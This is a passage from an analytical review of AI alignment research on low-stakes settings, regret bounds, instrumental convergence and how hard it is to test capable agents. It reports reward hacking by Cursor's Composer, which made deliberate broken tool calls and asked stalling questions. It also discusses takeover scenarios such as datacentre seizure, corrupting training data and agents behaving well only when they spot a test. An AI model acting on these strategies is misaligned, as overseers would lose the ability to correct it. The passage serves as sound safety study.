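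Reinforcement learning theory calls such situations traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that forces the agent's regret to grow at least in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. Her example has two actions, a and b. The agent earns a reward of 1 on every step as long as it chooses a, but once it chooses b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out, so every algorithm fails badly in at least one of them.

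Most learning guarantees avoid this by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Sometimes the environment resets after each episode. When it doesn't, the theory compares the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a trap can then count as a complete success, because it is doing as well as anyone could from inside the trap. Christiano's definition is better because U counts the full loss from the trap against the decision that led into it. His bound remains true when there are traps, but it is far too large to be useful.

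Exploration makes the problem worse. Learning algorithms usually try random actions now and then to see what happens, and Christiano's formal definition assumes that the AI sometimes does this too. Kosoy points out that an algorithm that keeps exploring eventually enters every trap it encounters. That is acceptable for an agent sorting messages but not for one flying a spacecraft.

Her solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only when every explanation it still considers plausible implies that the action is safe. If constants are ignored, the agent's regret over a planning horizon of 10,000 steps is about 1,000, and it consults the advisor about 10 times. But the constants are not small, and the proof covers only a finite number of possible environments, states and actions.

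Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many possible situations, though still a finite number of actions, and make avoiding catastrophe the whole objective. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability that it avoids catastrophe over all T steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, just as people in real life find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

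They require the total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas the usual theory requires this only of the average regret. Suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe at each step is 1/√T. Its average regret approaches zero as T grows, so the agent is learning well by the usual standard. But with T = 10,000, it has a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step, and its chance of surviving all of them is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

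The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help on only a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions and picks the safe action in each one independently, so asking about one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

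The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The second, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the extra risk from reusing the advice is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. The algorithm follows a standard learning method in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The learning method keeps mistakes infrequent, and the requests for help keep the harm from each mistake small. Both the total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

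The share of decisions on which the agent asks for help can go to zero very slowly. The number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent making 10,000 decisions would ask about 2,150 times with one feature and about 8,000 times with ten. A real agent's situation takes far more than ten features to describe, so the theorem is better read as a proof that safe learning is possible than as an estimate of how much help an agent would need.

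*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards, in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. If the agent has a mentor and similar assumptions hold, its average regret and the rate at which it asks for help still go to zero.

These results show that formal guarantees don't need low stakes, but these guarantees rely on a mentor who is almost always safe and whom the agent consults *before* it acts. In Christiano's argument, the AI acts first and is corrected later. The theorems also cover only algorithms that ask for help whenever their rules require it, so they wouldn't apply to an AI that hid its uncertainty because it preferred to act alone.

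### Harm that builds up in small steps

Christiano says that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision by an AI matters much in that world, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still get steadily worse.

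In the worked example, with ρ = 100, one decision can lose at most 0.01% of the total value, but 10,000 decisions can lose all of it. Retraining is supposed to stop the losses long before that point, but it works only if the training signal reflects the small loss at each step. The derivation assumes that developers can calculate U exactly. Christiano concedes that they can't, since the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, so he aims only to do as well as the aligned model in expectation. If the people who rate the AI's outputs slightly prefer the harmful ones, training will make the AI more harmful, even though its regret may be very low when measured by their mistaken ratings.

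In his interview with Filan, Christiano called this kind of decline his default picture of how AI could go wrong. He thought the world was more likely to "gradually drift off the rails", with people understanding less and less of what was happening, than to end up in a war between people and machines. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing seems to come of them, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. By the time people want to take the work back, the AI systems may control what people would need to do so.

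At that point a single decision, such as refusing to be switched off, could matter a great deal. Strictly speaking, this means the setting was never low-stakes, because ρ has to cover every situation the AI systems can bring about, including those they reach slowly. But someone who measured the stakes of each early decision separately would not have detected this.

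## Whether stakes belong to the environment or to the agent

Christiano's definition of low stakes doesn't mention how capable the AI is. Both he and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, meant low stakes to be a fact about the environment. They discussed this in the comments under Christiano's 2021 post, *Low stakes alignment*.

Shah, who had drafted a summary of the post, liked the assumption as a way to ignore distribution shift for a while, but he did not expect it to hold in practice. At first he thought other assumptions, such as that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function, would give researchers an equally clean problem. Christiano replied that the meaning of this alternative was unclear, because a reward function can extend from the training examples to new situations in several reasonable ways, and Shah's assumption doesn't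 specify which one the AI is supposed to follow.

Shah then came to prefer the low-stakes assumption because it concerns the environment, which is an input to the developers' problem, while the alternative concerns the AI system, which is the output. In his interview with Filan, Christiano said this difference matters because researchers who assume that part of their algorithm works tend to leave more and more of the difficulty to that part, which he called a "magical ingredient". If they assume only that nothing in the world can go wrong very fast, they still have to solve the rest of the problem.

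Christiano conceded to Shah that the utility U depends on the training procedure, so a developer could still cheat, though he felt "much, much better" about this than about the alternatives. The dependence arises partly because U assumes an aligned system makes all the later decisions, and how much damage that system can repair depends on how well developers have trained it. A more capable AI can therefore lower the measured stakes. Suppose the payment agent sends $1 million to a stranger. The decision costs $500,000 if its aligned successor could trace the money and recover half, but the full million if the successor can only send payments.

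Another commenter wondered whether assuming fixed low stakes might favour training regimes that raise the stakes in the real world. This could easily happen, because the regret bound improves as retraining gets faster, which is a reason to train an AI continuously on its live work. But then each new version starts acting in the world within hours, after less testing. Because ρ is fixed by assumption, the bound doesn't account for anything the new version might do that the old one couldn't.

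Christiano didn't expect low stakes to hold everywhere either. He told Filan that deployed AI systems would almost certainly be able to fail so quickly that an average-case guarantee could not bound the harm from individual bad decisions. He imagined a system that appears to work well but, in one of every quadrillion decisions, decides to start killing all the humans. If a system with only a thermostat's abilities made the same decision, nothing would happen. The stakes therefore seem to depend on the agent as well as the environment.

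### Two readings of ρ

The post defines ρ as a bound on the "maximum possible" difference in utility between two outputs. That maximum could be taken over every output the channel allows, or only over the outputs a particular AI could come up with.

A bank's payment server might accept one particular 40-character command that would empty every account. A person typing at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would produce that command with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹ per attempt, because there are 95⁴⁰ possible strings of that length. If a billion such typists had each made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had typed it would still be below 10⁻⁴³. A competent agent that knows the system could type the command at any time.

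On the literal reading, ρ covers every possible output, so it is the same for the typist and the agent, and capability matters only through the successor's ability to repair damage. The post supports this reading because it assumes that the AI sometimes behaves randomly for exploration, so that U is defined as an expectation even for outputs the AI would not otherwise choose. If exploration can produce any string, then every string has a utility and the maximum covers them all.

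On the literal reading, any channel through which some string could do great harm is already high-stakes, whoever is typing. That includes the payment server and probably most channels that carry free text to people with any power. A 500-character note to a clerk can take about 10⁹⁸⁹ forms, and some of them contain her manager's password or perfectly imitate his style. On this reading, the critics are wrong that low-stakes settings disappear as agents become more capable, because most of the settings they have in mind were never low-stakes, even when a crude chatbot wrote the notes. But nobody would demand a worst-case guarantee from the random typist, so the literal reading is hard to accept as an account of what people worry about.

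The literal reading is still very useful when there are few possible outputs. If an agent can only choose one of three labels for a message, its developers can work out the worst each label could do. Suppose that is a few wasted minutes in every situation the labels could bring about. Then, provided nothing but the label gets out, the finding holds for any AI they might install, even one far more intelligent than they are, and they don't need to measure its capability.

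On the practical reading, ρ covers only outputs that the agent would have a non-negligible chance of producing if it tried. The definition includes "if it tried" because an agent's honesty doesn't lower the stakes. The typist's ρ is now close to zero, while the competent agent's is everything in the bank.

If a stronger agent can find every output a weaker one can, greater capability in a fixed environment either raises the practical ρ or leaves it unchanged. The practical ρ can never exceed the literal ρ, which is the most any agent could do through that channel.

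An agent's capability matters more when the harmful output is harder to produce by accident. If the server asks for confirmation before deleting all its records and accepts a single "y", the random typist deletes them after about 95 attempts on average. Typing a particular six-character command would take about 735 billion attempts, or roughly 200,000 years at 10,000 a day. Replacing the typist with a genius therefore changes the first danger little compared with the second.

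Christiano's remarks to Filan fit the practical reading better than his formula does. He says a robot army that killed everyone would not have done so at random, because something must keep the process on track to produce such a "highly specific sequence of actions". He calls an output optimised for some end if learning that the AI chose it makes you think it more likely to lead to that end. By this test, a string from the random typist isn't optimised for theft, because learning that he typed it gives you no reason to think it would empty an account. Learning that an expert thief typed the same string would give you a very good reason to think so.

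This test depends on what the observer knows. Christiano points out that if he knew which packets of data would lead to disaster, he could block them. He is frightened by an algorithm whose outputs are especially likely to be valuable and especially likely to be disastrous, for reasons he doesn't understand in either case. A bank can likewise ban the commands it knows to be dangerous, but this lowers the practical ρ only if the agent can't find an equally harmful command that the bank missed.

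*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a formal measure that somewhat resembles the practical reading. Empowerment is an agent's ability to influence the system it acts in, measured with information theory. The paper's main metric, effective empowerment, averages this influence over the states an agent encounters while following its actual policy. An agent with higher effective empowerment has more influence over future events and, if rewards are uniformly distributed, can expect to earn more reward. The random typist would score very low even with full access to the server.

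Effective empowerment has two drawbacks as a measure of stakes, though. It is an average, so one moment of enormous leverage among thousands of trivial ones may barely change the score. It also depends on what the agent does, not on what it could do, so an AI waiting for the right moment to use its abilities would score low until it used them.

The practical reading also loses some of what Christiano and Shah valued. Assuming that the practical ρ is small partly means assuming that the AI can't find harmful outputs, which is an assumption about the AI. A developer could satisfy this assumption by training a weak system, and would have to check it again for every stronger one.

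Whether stakes depend on the agent also matters for the regret bound, because retraining tends to make the AI more capable. In the earlier example, with ρ = 10 and 10,000 decisions, the bound ρk√T allowed the AI to lose 10% of the total value. If the run is four times as long and ρ stays at 10, the allowed loss falls to 5%. But if ρ doubles to 20 over the longer run, the allowed loss is still 10%. In general, using the AI for longer doesn't improve the guarantee if ρ grows as fast as √T, and the guarantee gets worse if ρ grows faster.

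### What the feared actions do to the bound

Of the actions critics fear, causing an irreversible loss is the simplest to express in Christiano's terms. If one output destroys something nobody can recover, ρ must be at least as large as the whole loss.

Seizing resources also raises ρ, though the harm may show up one step late, as when an agent switches off a bank's alarm before emptying the account. If the agent takes control of a thousand of the company's computers, the seizure itself seems to do almost no harm, because an aligned successor would hand them back. The harm appears in the next decision, when an agent that isn't aligned can misuse them.

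Disabling oversight mainly affects the retraining latency, k. Christiano described to Filan an AI that manages a warehouse's logistics. Data on how well deliveries went travels back to a data centre, where developers may train on it months later. An AI that cares only about those numbers has a reason to falsify them. The first time it does, people eventually find out and add a training example showing that this was bad. The AI might learn from the example to stop falsifying data, or it might learn never to let such an example reach the data centre. In the second case, it would try to control the incoming data permanently, and no later correction would reach it.

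The definition handles this badly. As measured by U, falsifying one week's figures does very little harm, because the aligned system that the definition assumes will take over would restore the true ones. And k is a constant in the definition, so no output can lengthen it. The natural fix is to set k to the longest latency the AI could bring about, just as ρ has to cover every situation the AI could bring about.

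With that repair, an AI that can block correction permanently has a k as large as T. The better bound for delayed feedback, ρ√(kT), then becomes ρT, the limit for an AI that never learns. In the worked example, this is 10% of the total value, which might be tolerable if ρ stayed at 10. But an agent that has switched off its oversight can usually do more harm with its next decision than before, so ρ is likely to rise along with k.

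A mild version of this has already happened. The company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. One broken call does little harm, but the failures it hid never entered the training data, so for those tasks k was effectively infinite even though the developers were retraining several times a day.

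The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer had also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. It would have edited less and less, but the developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Ordinary training towards a flawed reward is enough to explain both cases, and neither suggests that Composer planned to escape oversight.

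These cases also bear on the commenter's question about training regimes. Jackson and colleagues think reward exploitation is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a live model can take advantage of every stage at which the company collects and processes data. They add that exploitation is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when they haven't got what they wanted, while a simulated test just records a higher score. But this helps only with failures that users can see.

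### Speed and copies

Retraining takes a certain number of hours, but k counts decisions. An AI that works faster, or runs as more copies, therefore has a larger k even if its developers retrain it exactly as often as before:

k = decisions per hour × hours until retraining takes effect.

Cursor also has a model called Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. By a rough estimate, k is therefore at least 25 to 33 million, at a company that retrains unusually often. According to Jain, most other providers release a new model every few months. At Tab's volume, a model would make 36 billion decisions in three months.

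A k of 25 million is harmless here because ρ is tiny. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. If one bad suggestion loses at most as much as one good suggestion gains, and the unknown constant is again set to 1, the bound for delayed feedback limits the loss to 25% of the total value after a day and 2.5% after a hundred days. Christiano's original bound would guarantee nothing for more than 4,000 years. But if the same model were approving payments, and each payment could lose the company $10, the company could lose $250 million before the first correction took effect.

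Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, since they share weights. If an unusual invoice fools one copy, it probably fools the others, and a thousand copies can pay it in the time one clerk would take to read it. Christiano raised the more worrying possibility that many AI systems might act together and permanently corrupt the data returning to the data centres. His definition lists their outputs one after another, so a coordinated attack looks like a long series of minor decisions.

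Longer tasks also increase latency. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect more capable agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but also clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result. Anthropic similarly found that people supervise agents less closely on complex tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

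Capability doesn't fully explain this. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic observes that this growth didn't jump sharply when new models came out, and suggests that users were also becoming more trusting and more ambitious. People decide how many copies to run and how long to leave them alone. A company could hold k down by making its agents wait for the next retraining, though it would lose much of the speed it was paying for.

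### A hundred harmless steps

Some disasters have many preconditions. Suppose an agent can cause a loss of 1,000,000 units only after completing 100 individually harmless steps, such as creating an account, asking for a routine permission, or copying a configuration file. As measured by U, almost all of the loss comes at the last step.

ρ is therefore 1,000,000, and the definition correctly classifies the setting as high-stakes. But this doesn't help the developers train the agent. Even if they could calculate U exactly and retrained after every decision, the first 99 steps would give them almost nothing to correct. Fast retraining protects people only when something looks like a mistake before it is too late.

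Developers could measure each step by what the actual agent would go on to do, instead of what an aligned one would do. The early steps would then look as dangerous as they are. But if refusing any one of the 100 steps would have prevented the disaster, this method assigns the full loss to every step. The total is then 100,000,000 units, a hundred times the real loss, so the per-step losses no longer add up to the regret. Developers could instead penalise each precondition by 10,000 units. The penalties would add up correctly, and training could respond to the first step. But the real ρ would still be 1,000,000, and the developers would have to know the preconditions in advance.

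A long chain of preconditions is a very good defence against accidents. If only one of ten options at each step advances the plan, an agent choosing at random completes all 100 steps in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes it even less dangerous than the random typist. Those odds don't apply to an agent that can plan, because it doesn't choose its steps at random.

A long chain of steps can still help against a planning agent if people review its work. If reviewers had an independent 5% chance of noticing something wrong at each step, they would miss all 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. But an agent that understood what the reviewers look for could choose steps that seem normal to them. If that reduced their chance of noticing to 0.1% per step, the agent would complete the whole plan undetected about 90% of the time.

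## The objection in its strong form, 2022

The best-known argument that capable agents make nearly every setting high-stakes is *AGI Ruin*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. The essay lists 43 reasons to expect that building AGI soon would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky believes that researchers who could retry without limit would learn within a hundred years which ideas for aligning an AI work. But he thinks AGI is so deadly because they have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. This amounts to denying that a powerful AI will ever work in a low-stakes setting, where people survive their mistakes and can learn from them.

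### From capability to high stakes

Yudkowsky doesn't use Christiano's terms or arrange his points as a proof, but together they support this argument:

1. *A more capable agent can reach more options.* Point 12 of the essay is that operating at a higher level of intelligence opens up options that a less intelligent system didn't have. Point 3 gives examples. One AI has permission to build a dangerous technology. Another has no permission but is clever enough to get online and pay somebody to help. A third breaks into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself.
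2. *In almost any useful setting, some of these options are irreversible or remove oversight.* According to point 2, a sufficiently capable mind with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming power. Point 10 adds that producing outputs for humans to look at is probably enough for an AI much smarter than they are.
3. *People can't list these options and close them in advance.* Yudkowsky says a powerful AI searches parts of the option space that people don't. They can't rely on experiments to find what they missed, because, as point 14 has it, an AI may first seriously consider replacing its operators when it expects to succeed.
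4. *Nearly every useful setting is therefore high-stakes for a capable enough agent.*

The claim about outputs that humans only read resembles Chalmers's argument about leakproof simulations. Chalmers hoped to make such a system safer by keeping it ignorant of human psychology. Yudkowsky points out that developers have instead trained their systems on terabytes of internet text.

If the argument is right, retraining fails when people need it most. According to point 10, developers can't train an AI to be safe by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, then hope that what it learned still holds once it is much stronger. That increase in capability causes a distribution shift, and the regret bound gives little assurance because the first serious error may be irreversible.

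### Safe because it is weak

A developer could accept all this and decide to build only weak systems. Yudkowsky replies that a sponge is also very safe, but that weak systems don't stop anyone else from building a strong one. He guesses that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

He concludes that somebody has to use an AI for a "pivotal" task, one that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it roughly shows the power required. He also argues that an AI weak enough to be safe couldn't do any pivotal task. If it could, people could presumably do the task now without waiting for better AI.

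This last step seems too quick. A million hours of competent work on computer security might not contain a single idea beyond human ability. Nobody can get that much work done by next month, but cheap AI labour could make it possible. Yudkowsky could answer that a million AI workers are no longer a weak system, and Christiano's definition of low stakes does count the actions of all AI systems together. But the danger from a huge amount of ordinary work is different from the danger of one mind having options that people can't imagine.

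A reviewer who reassessed the essay in 2026 objected that the phrase "pivotal act" suggests a single dramatic deed. Weaker AI systems might help by doing alignment research, demonstrating the risks to legislators or making it harder for a misaligned AI to gather power, and none of these has to save the world by itself. Yudkowsky considers such measures woefully inadequate. Whether he is right depends on how much time they would gain and how much time people need.

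There is some trade-off between safety and usefulness. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Michael Cohen discussed BoMAI, an agent he had helped design for a sealed room. He thought people could build such an agent, but that it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency, which would be inconvenient for some uses. A business would lose some speed and convenience, but far from all of the agent's value.

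### From some settings to nearly every setting

Yudkowsky's examples show, at most, that some settings would be high-stakes for a very capable AI. Whether this extends to nearly every useful setting depends a good deal on what "useful" means. The message-sorting agent is useful to its company, but if it can only choose one of three harmless labels, its setting stays low-stakes however intelligent it is.

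Yudkowsky might say that sorting messages won't prevent anyone from destroying the world. That is true, but this reply changes the claim. If only pivotal tasks count as useful, the argument no longer shows that the message sorter needs a worst-case guarantee. It shows only that an AI doing something enormous is in a high-stakes setting, which few people would dispute.

Yudkowsky makes a similar exception in the essay, allowing that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human in a very simple domain such as tic-tac-toe. He expects people to lose in complicated domains they understand poorly, and he thinks the human mind is one. So the argument is strongest for agents that write freely to people, produce software or give advice on subjects their readers can't check. These tasks are among the most valuable that agents do, but agents also do other work.

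The term "medium-bandwidth" doesn't make clear which jobs fall on which side of the line. A choice among three labels carries about 1.6 bits of information, so the sorting agent's 10,000 labels a day carry nearly 16,000 bits. A 500-character note carries at most about 3,300, so the labels carry almost five times as much. But the danger depends on who or what responds to the output, and how. A single bit that opened a dam would be far more dangerous than thousands of labels that nobody reads as a message and that each just move a customer to a queue.

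"Capable enough" can also mean two different things. The first claim is that every setting becomes high-stakes at some level of capability, which might vary widely between settings. The second is that AI will fairly soon reach a single level at which nearly all settings become high-stakes. If only the first is true, low-stakes settings disappear gradually, and developers may always have plenty left for the systems they have at the time. The three-label agent is a counterexample even to the first claim, unless it can get something out besides its labels. Yudkowsky needs something close to the second claim, and a few frightening examples don't establish it.

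His case that people can't foresee an AI's options is stronger. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they wouldn't know the physical laws the design relies on. Inspecting a plan is of limited help if the plan relies on facts the inspector doesn't know.

The 2026 reviewer replied that AI systems were already much better than he was at security research, yet did almost nothing he couldn't have understood if they had explained it to him. But understanding an honest explanation afterwards is much easier than predicting the action, and a hostile AI has no reason to explain itself honestly.

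People can sometimes block an agent's options without listing them. Unplugging a computer's only network cable blocks every attack that needs the cable, including those nobody has thought of. The developers still have to be right that it was the only connection and consider whatever channels remain. Yudkowsky's point is therefore persuasive for an agent that sends long messages to many people, but much less so for one whose developers can examine every possible output.

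### A small change in the wrong place

The stakes can be high even if an AI doesn't have superhuman abilities. Also in 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described a much more modest catastrophe. In his typical example, an AI gains control of the computers in the datacentre where it runs by making a small change to the datacentre's software. He called an action catastrophic if even very rare instances of it would be unacceptable from an AI that otherwise did what people wanted.

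Shlegeris was answering a puzzle about high-stakes alignment. Suppose an AI could take over the world in one action, and an overseer could reliably recognise catastrophic actions. Why not ask the AI for a few enormously helpful actions, such as solving alignment, and have the overseer check each one? Shlegeris replied that he wasn't assuming the AI was that powerful. The situation might just be so precarious that a few small changes could make people lose much of their control. If they could no longer see what was happening in the datacentre, the AI could slowly gain power through many later actions. In Christiano's terms, such a change lengthens the retraining latency, as the warehouse AI would if it controlled the data sent back to its developers.

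Shlegeris's scenario supports the critics' conclusion at a much lower level of capability than Yudkowsky had in mind. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on where people put the AI. Changing a few lines of code may take only a good engineer's skill. The change is catastrophic because the code controls the AI's own datacentre and takes effect before anyone has checked it properly. If the same AI worked on a staff holiday-booking page and had no access to anything else, its worst edit might make some employees lose their bookings.

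Shlegeris's example also makes the dangerous options easier to list. A datacentre has a lot of software, but its operators can at least ask which parts control access and who may change them, which they can't do for every way of influencing a human mind.

Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI risk, thought this picture was too narrow, because an AI might instead break into a remote server, persuade a stranger to buy it computing power, or convince a researcher that it deserved more. Shlegeris accepted most of these as further examples of his point that the AI takes resources from people in a way that stops them from observing or interfering with it. He later wished he had said that the typical catastrophe was either taking control of the datacentre or escaping from it.

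Habryka's bleaker objection was that the AI probably wouldn't have to take anything. He expected the most reckless developers to give it nearly complete access to the datacentre and put it in charge of its own training, unless it openly signalled that it was hostile. People may be able to choose a low-stakes setting for an AI, but this is less reassuring because the least careful developers will also be choosing settings for theirs.

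Yudkowsky also thought that securing the datacentre would leave the harder problem of dealing with AI systems much smarter than people. He saw no easy way to stop further AI development without a system that could also kill nearly everyone. Shlegeris replied that if people could already evaluate an AI's actions and hadn't lost control, a powerful AI could do enormous good in a small number of actions, and people would only need to oversee those. He therefore didn't think most of the risk from rare catastrophic actions came from such huge interventions. His reply assumes that an overseer can judge the actions of a much smarter AI, which Yudkowsky denies.

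In his interview, Cohen said that how capable an agent must be to escape human control depends on the world it is in. People might build a world where escape takes a great deal of intelligence, he said, or "sleepwalk" into one where an AI barely smarter than they are could manage it.

### Having an option and taking it

Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to use the dangerous options it finds because he accepts the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers have since examined how much the thesis predicts.

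Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

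Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that power is useful to an AI therefore doesn't show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it.

Turner and colleagues tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021 they proved that states with more options tend to be more valuable under most reward functions, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

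Thorstad asks what would happen if the designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most shuffles would now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it too, the danger is very easy to fix. But if they would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, we can learn little about what they will choose by counting states.

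Thorstad makes the point again with the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. If the man could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. This is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. It doesn't show that training will give an AI decent values, and Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no for sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, as the title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests.

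Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one path offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first path. If that path extends the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get there.

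In real choices, most paths open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. His proof uses a choice between two paths, which can be illustrated with ten outcomes. On one path, the agent rules out one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other nine. On the other, it picks a favourite, which gets a 25% chance, and the other nine get 8.3% each.

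An agent that finds one outcome worthless and all the others perfect has an expected utility of 1 on the first path and 0.92 on the second. An agent that wants only one outcome and finds the others worthless has an expected utility of 0.11 on the first path and 0.25 on the second. The two agents choose different paths, so nobody can predict which path an agent will take without knowing something about its goals.

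Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer anything else to it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But the agent still might not gamble on getting it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.5 from cooperating should try to seize power only if its chance of success is above 50%, and an agent that expects 0.95 only if its chance is above 95%.

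Tarsney concludes that we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't get near absolute power. We learn more from it about agents with a good chance of absolute power, which would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage. If the critics are right that capability brings such chances within reach, capability both raises the stakes and strengthens the temptation.

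None of this affects whether a setting is high-stakes. If Thorstad had the keys to the vault, the bank would be in a high-stakes setting however honest he was. The worst-case requirement concerns what people must be able to rule out before they trust an agent with an option, so it applies whether or not the agent would take that option. An agent that makes a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, has about a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

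The agent doesn't need to want power for this to happen. It might misunderstand an instruction or follow one from a criminal. But most of the options that greater capability adds require the agent to aim at them or someone to direct it to them. It wouldn't reach them by accident, just as the random typist would never produce the 40-character command.

So the argument can establish high stakes without assuming a desire for power, but it needs that desire or a similar aim to make disaster likely. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is very likely. He says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, which shows that he isn't mainly worried about a rare failure in a generally well-behaved system. Thorstad's and Tarsney's doubts weaken this forecast much more than they weaken the claim about stakes.

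### Why a safe test may reveal little

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that giving a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent a dangerous option and watching what it does is unlikely to reveal the problem. They define long-term planning agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time. If such an agent maximises reward and people may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the loop when it gets the opportunity.

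If the testers offer a real opportunity to escape, the agent may take it, but if the opportunity is fake, the agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) had already observed that it may be unsafe to run the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize a real opportunity to escape. They test it with a fake opportunity, which an agent of that kind would recognise 90% of the time. If the agent behaves well, the developers should lower their estimate only to about 9%. Ten such tests would reduce it to just under 4% if the agent had an independent 10% chance of being fooled each time. But if the tests share a flaw that always gives them away, the estimate should stay at 10% however many the agent passes.

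Cohen thinks researchers could easily mistake early success for progress. They might spend years fooling the most advanced agents of the day and publish hundreds of papers on how well it worked, but none of those results would apply to the first agent that recognized the deception. He and his co-authors therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

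*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* grants that perfectly realistic tests without precautions might cause the harm they are meant to prevent. But it argues that today's tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. For instance, testers can give the agent goals that are unlikely to lead to serious harm, or hide harmless "flags" in a well-secured environment for it to capture.

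Newer experiments are designed to make the fake opportunities less obvious. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) sets tasks that resemble ordinary office workflows and records whether a model remarks that it may be taking part in an evaluation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a simulated environment to vary an agent's opportunity to do something unsafe without changing the pressure to reach its goal. The chance to cross a boundary can come late in the task, after the agent has committed to a permitted approach. Researchers can then measure how much an agent's behaviour changes just because an unsafe option is there.

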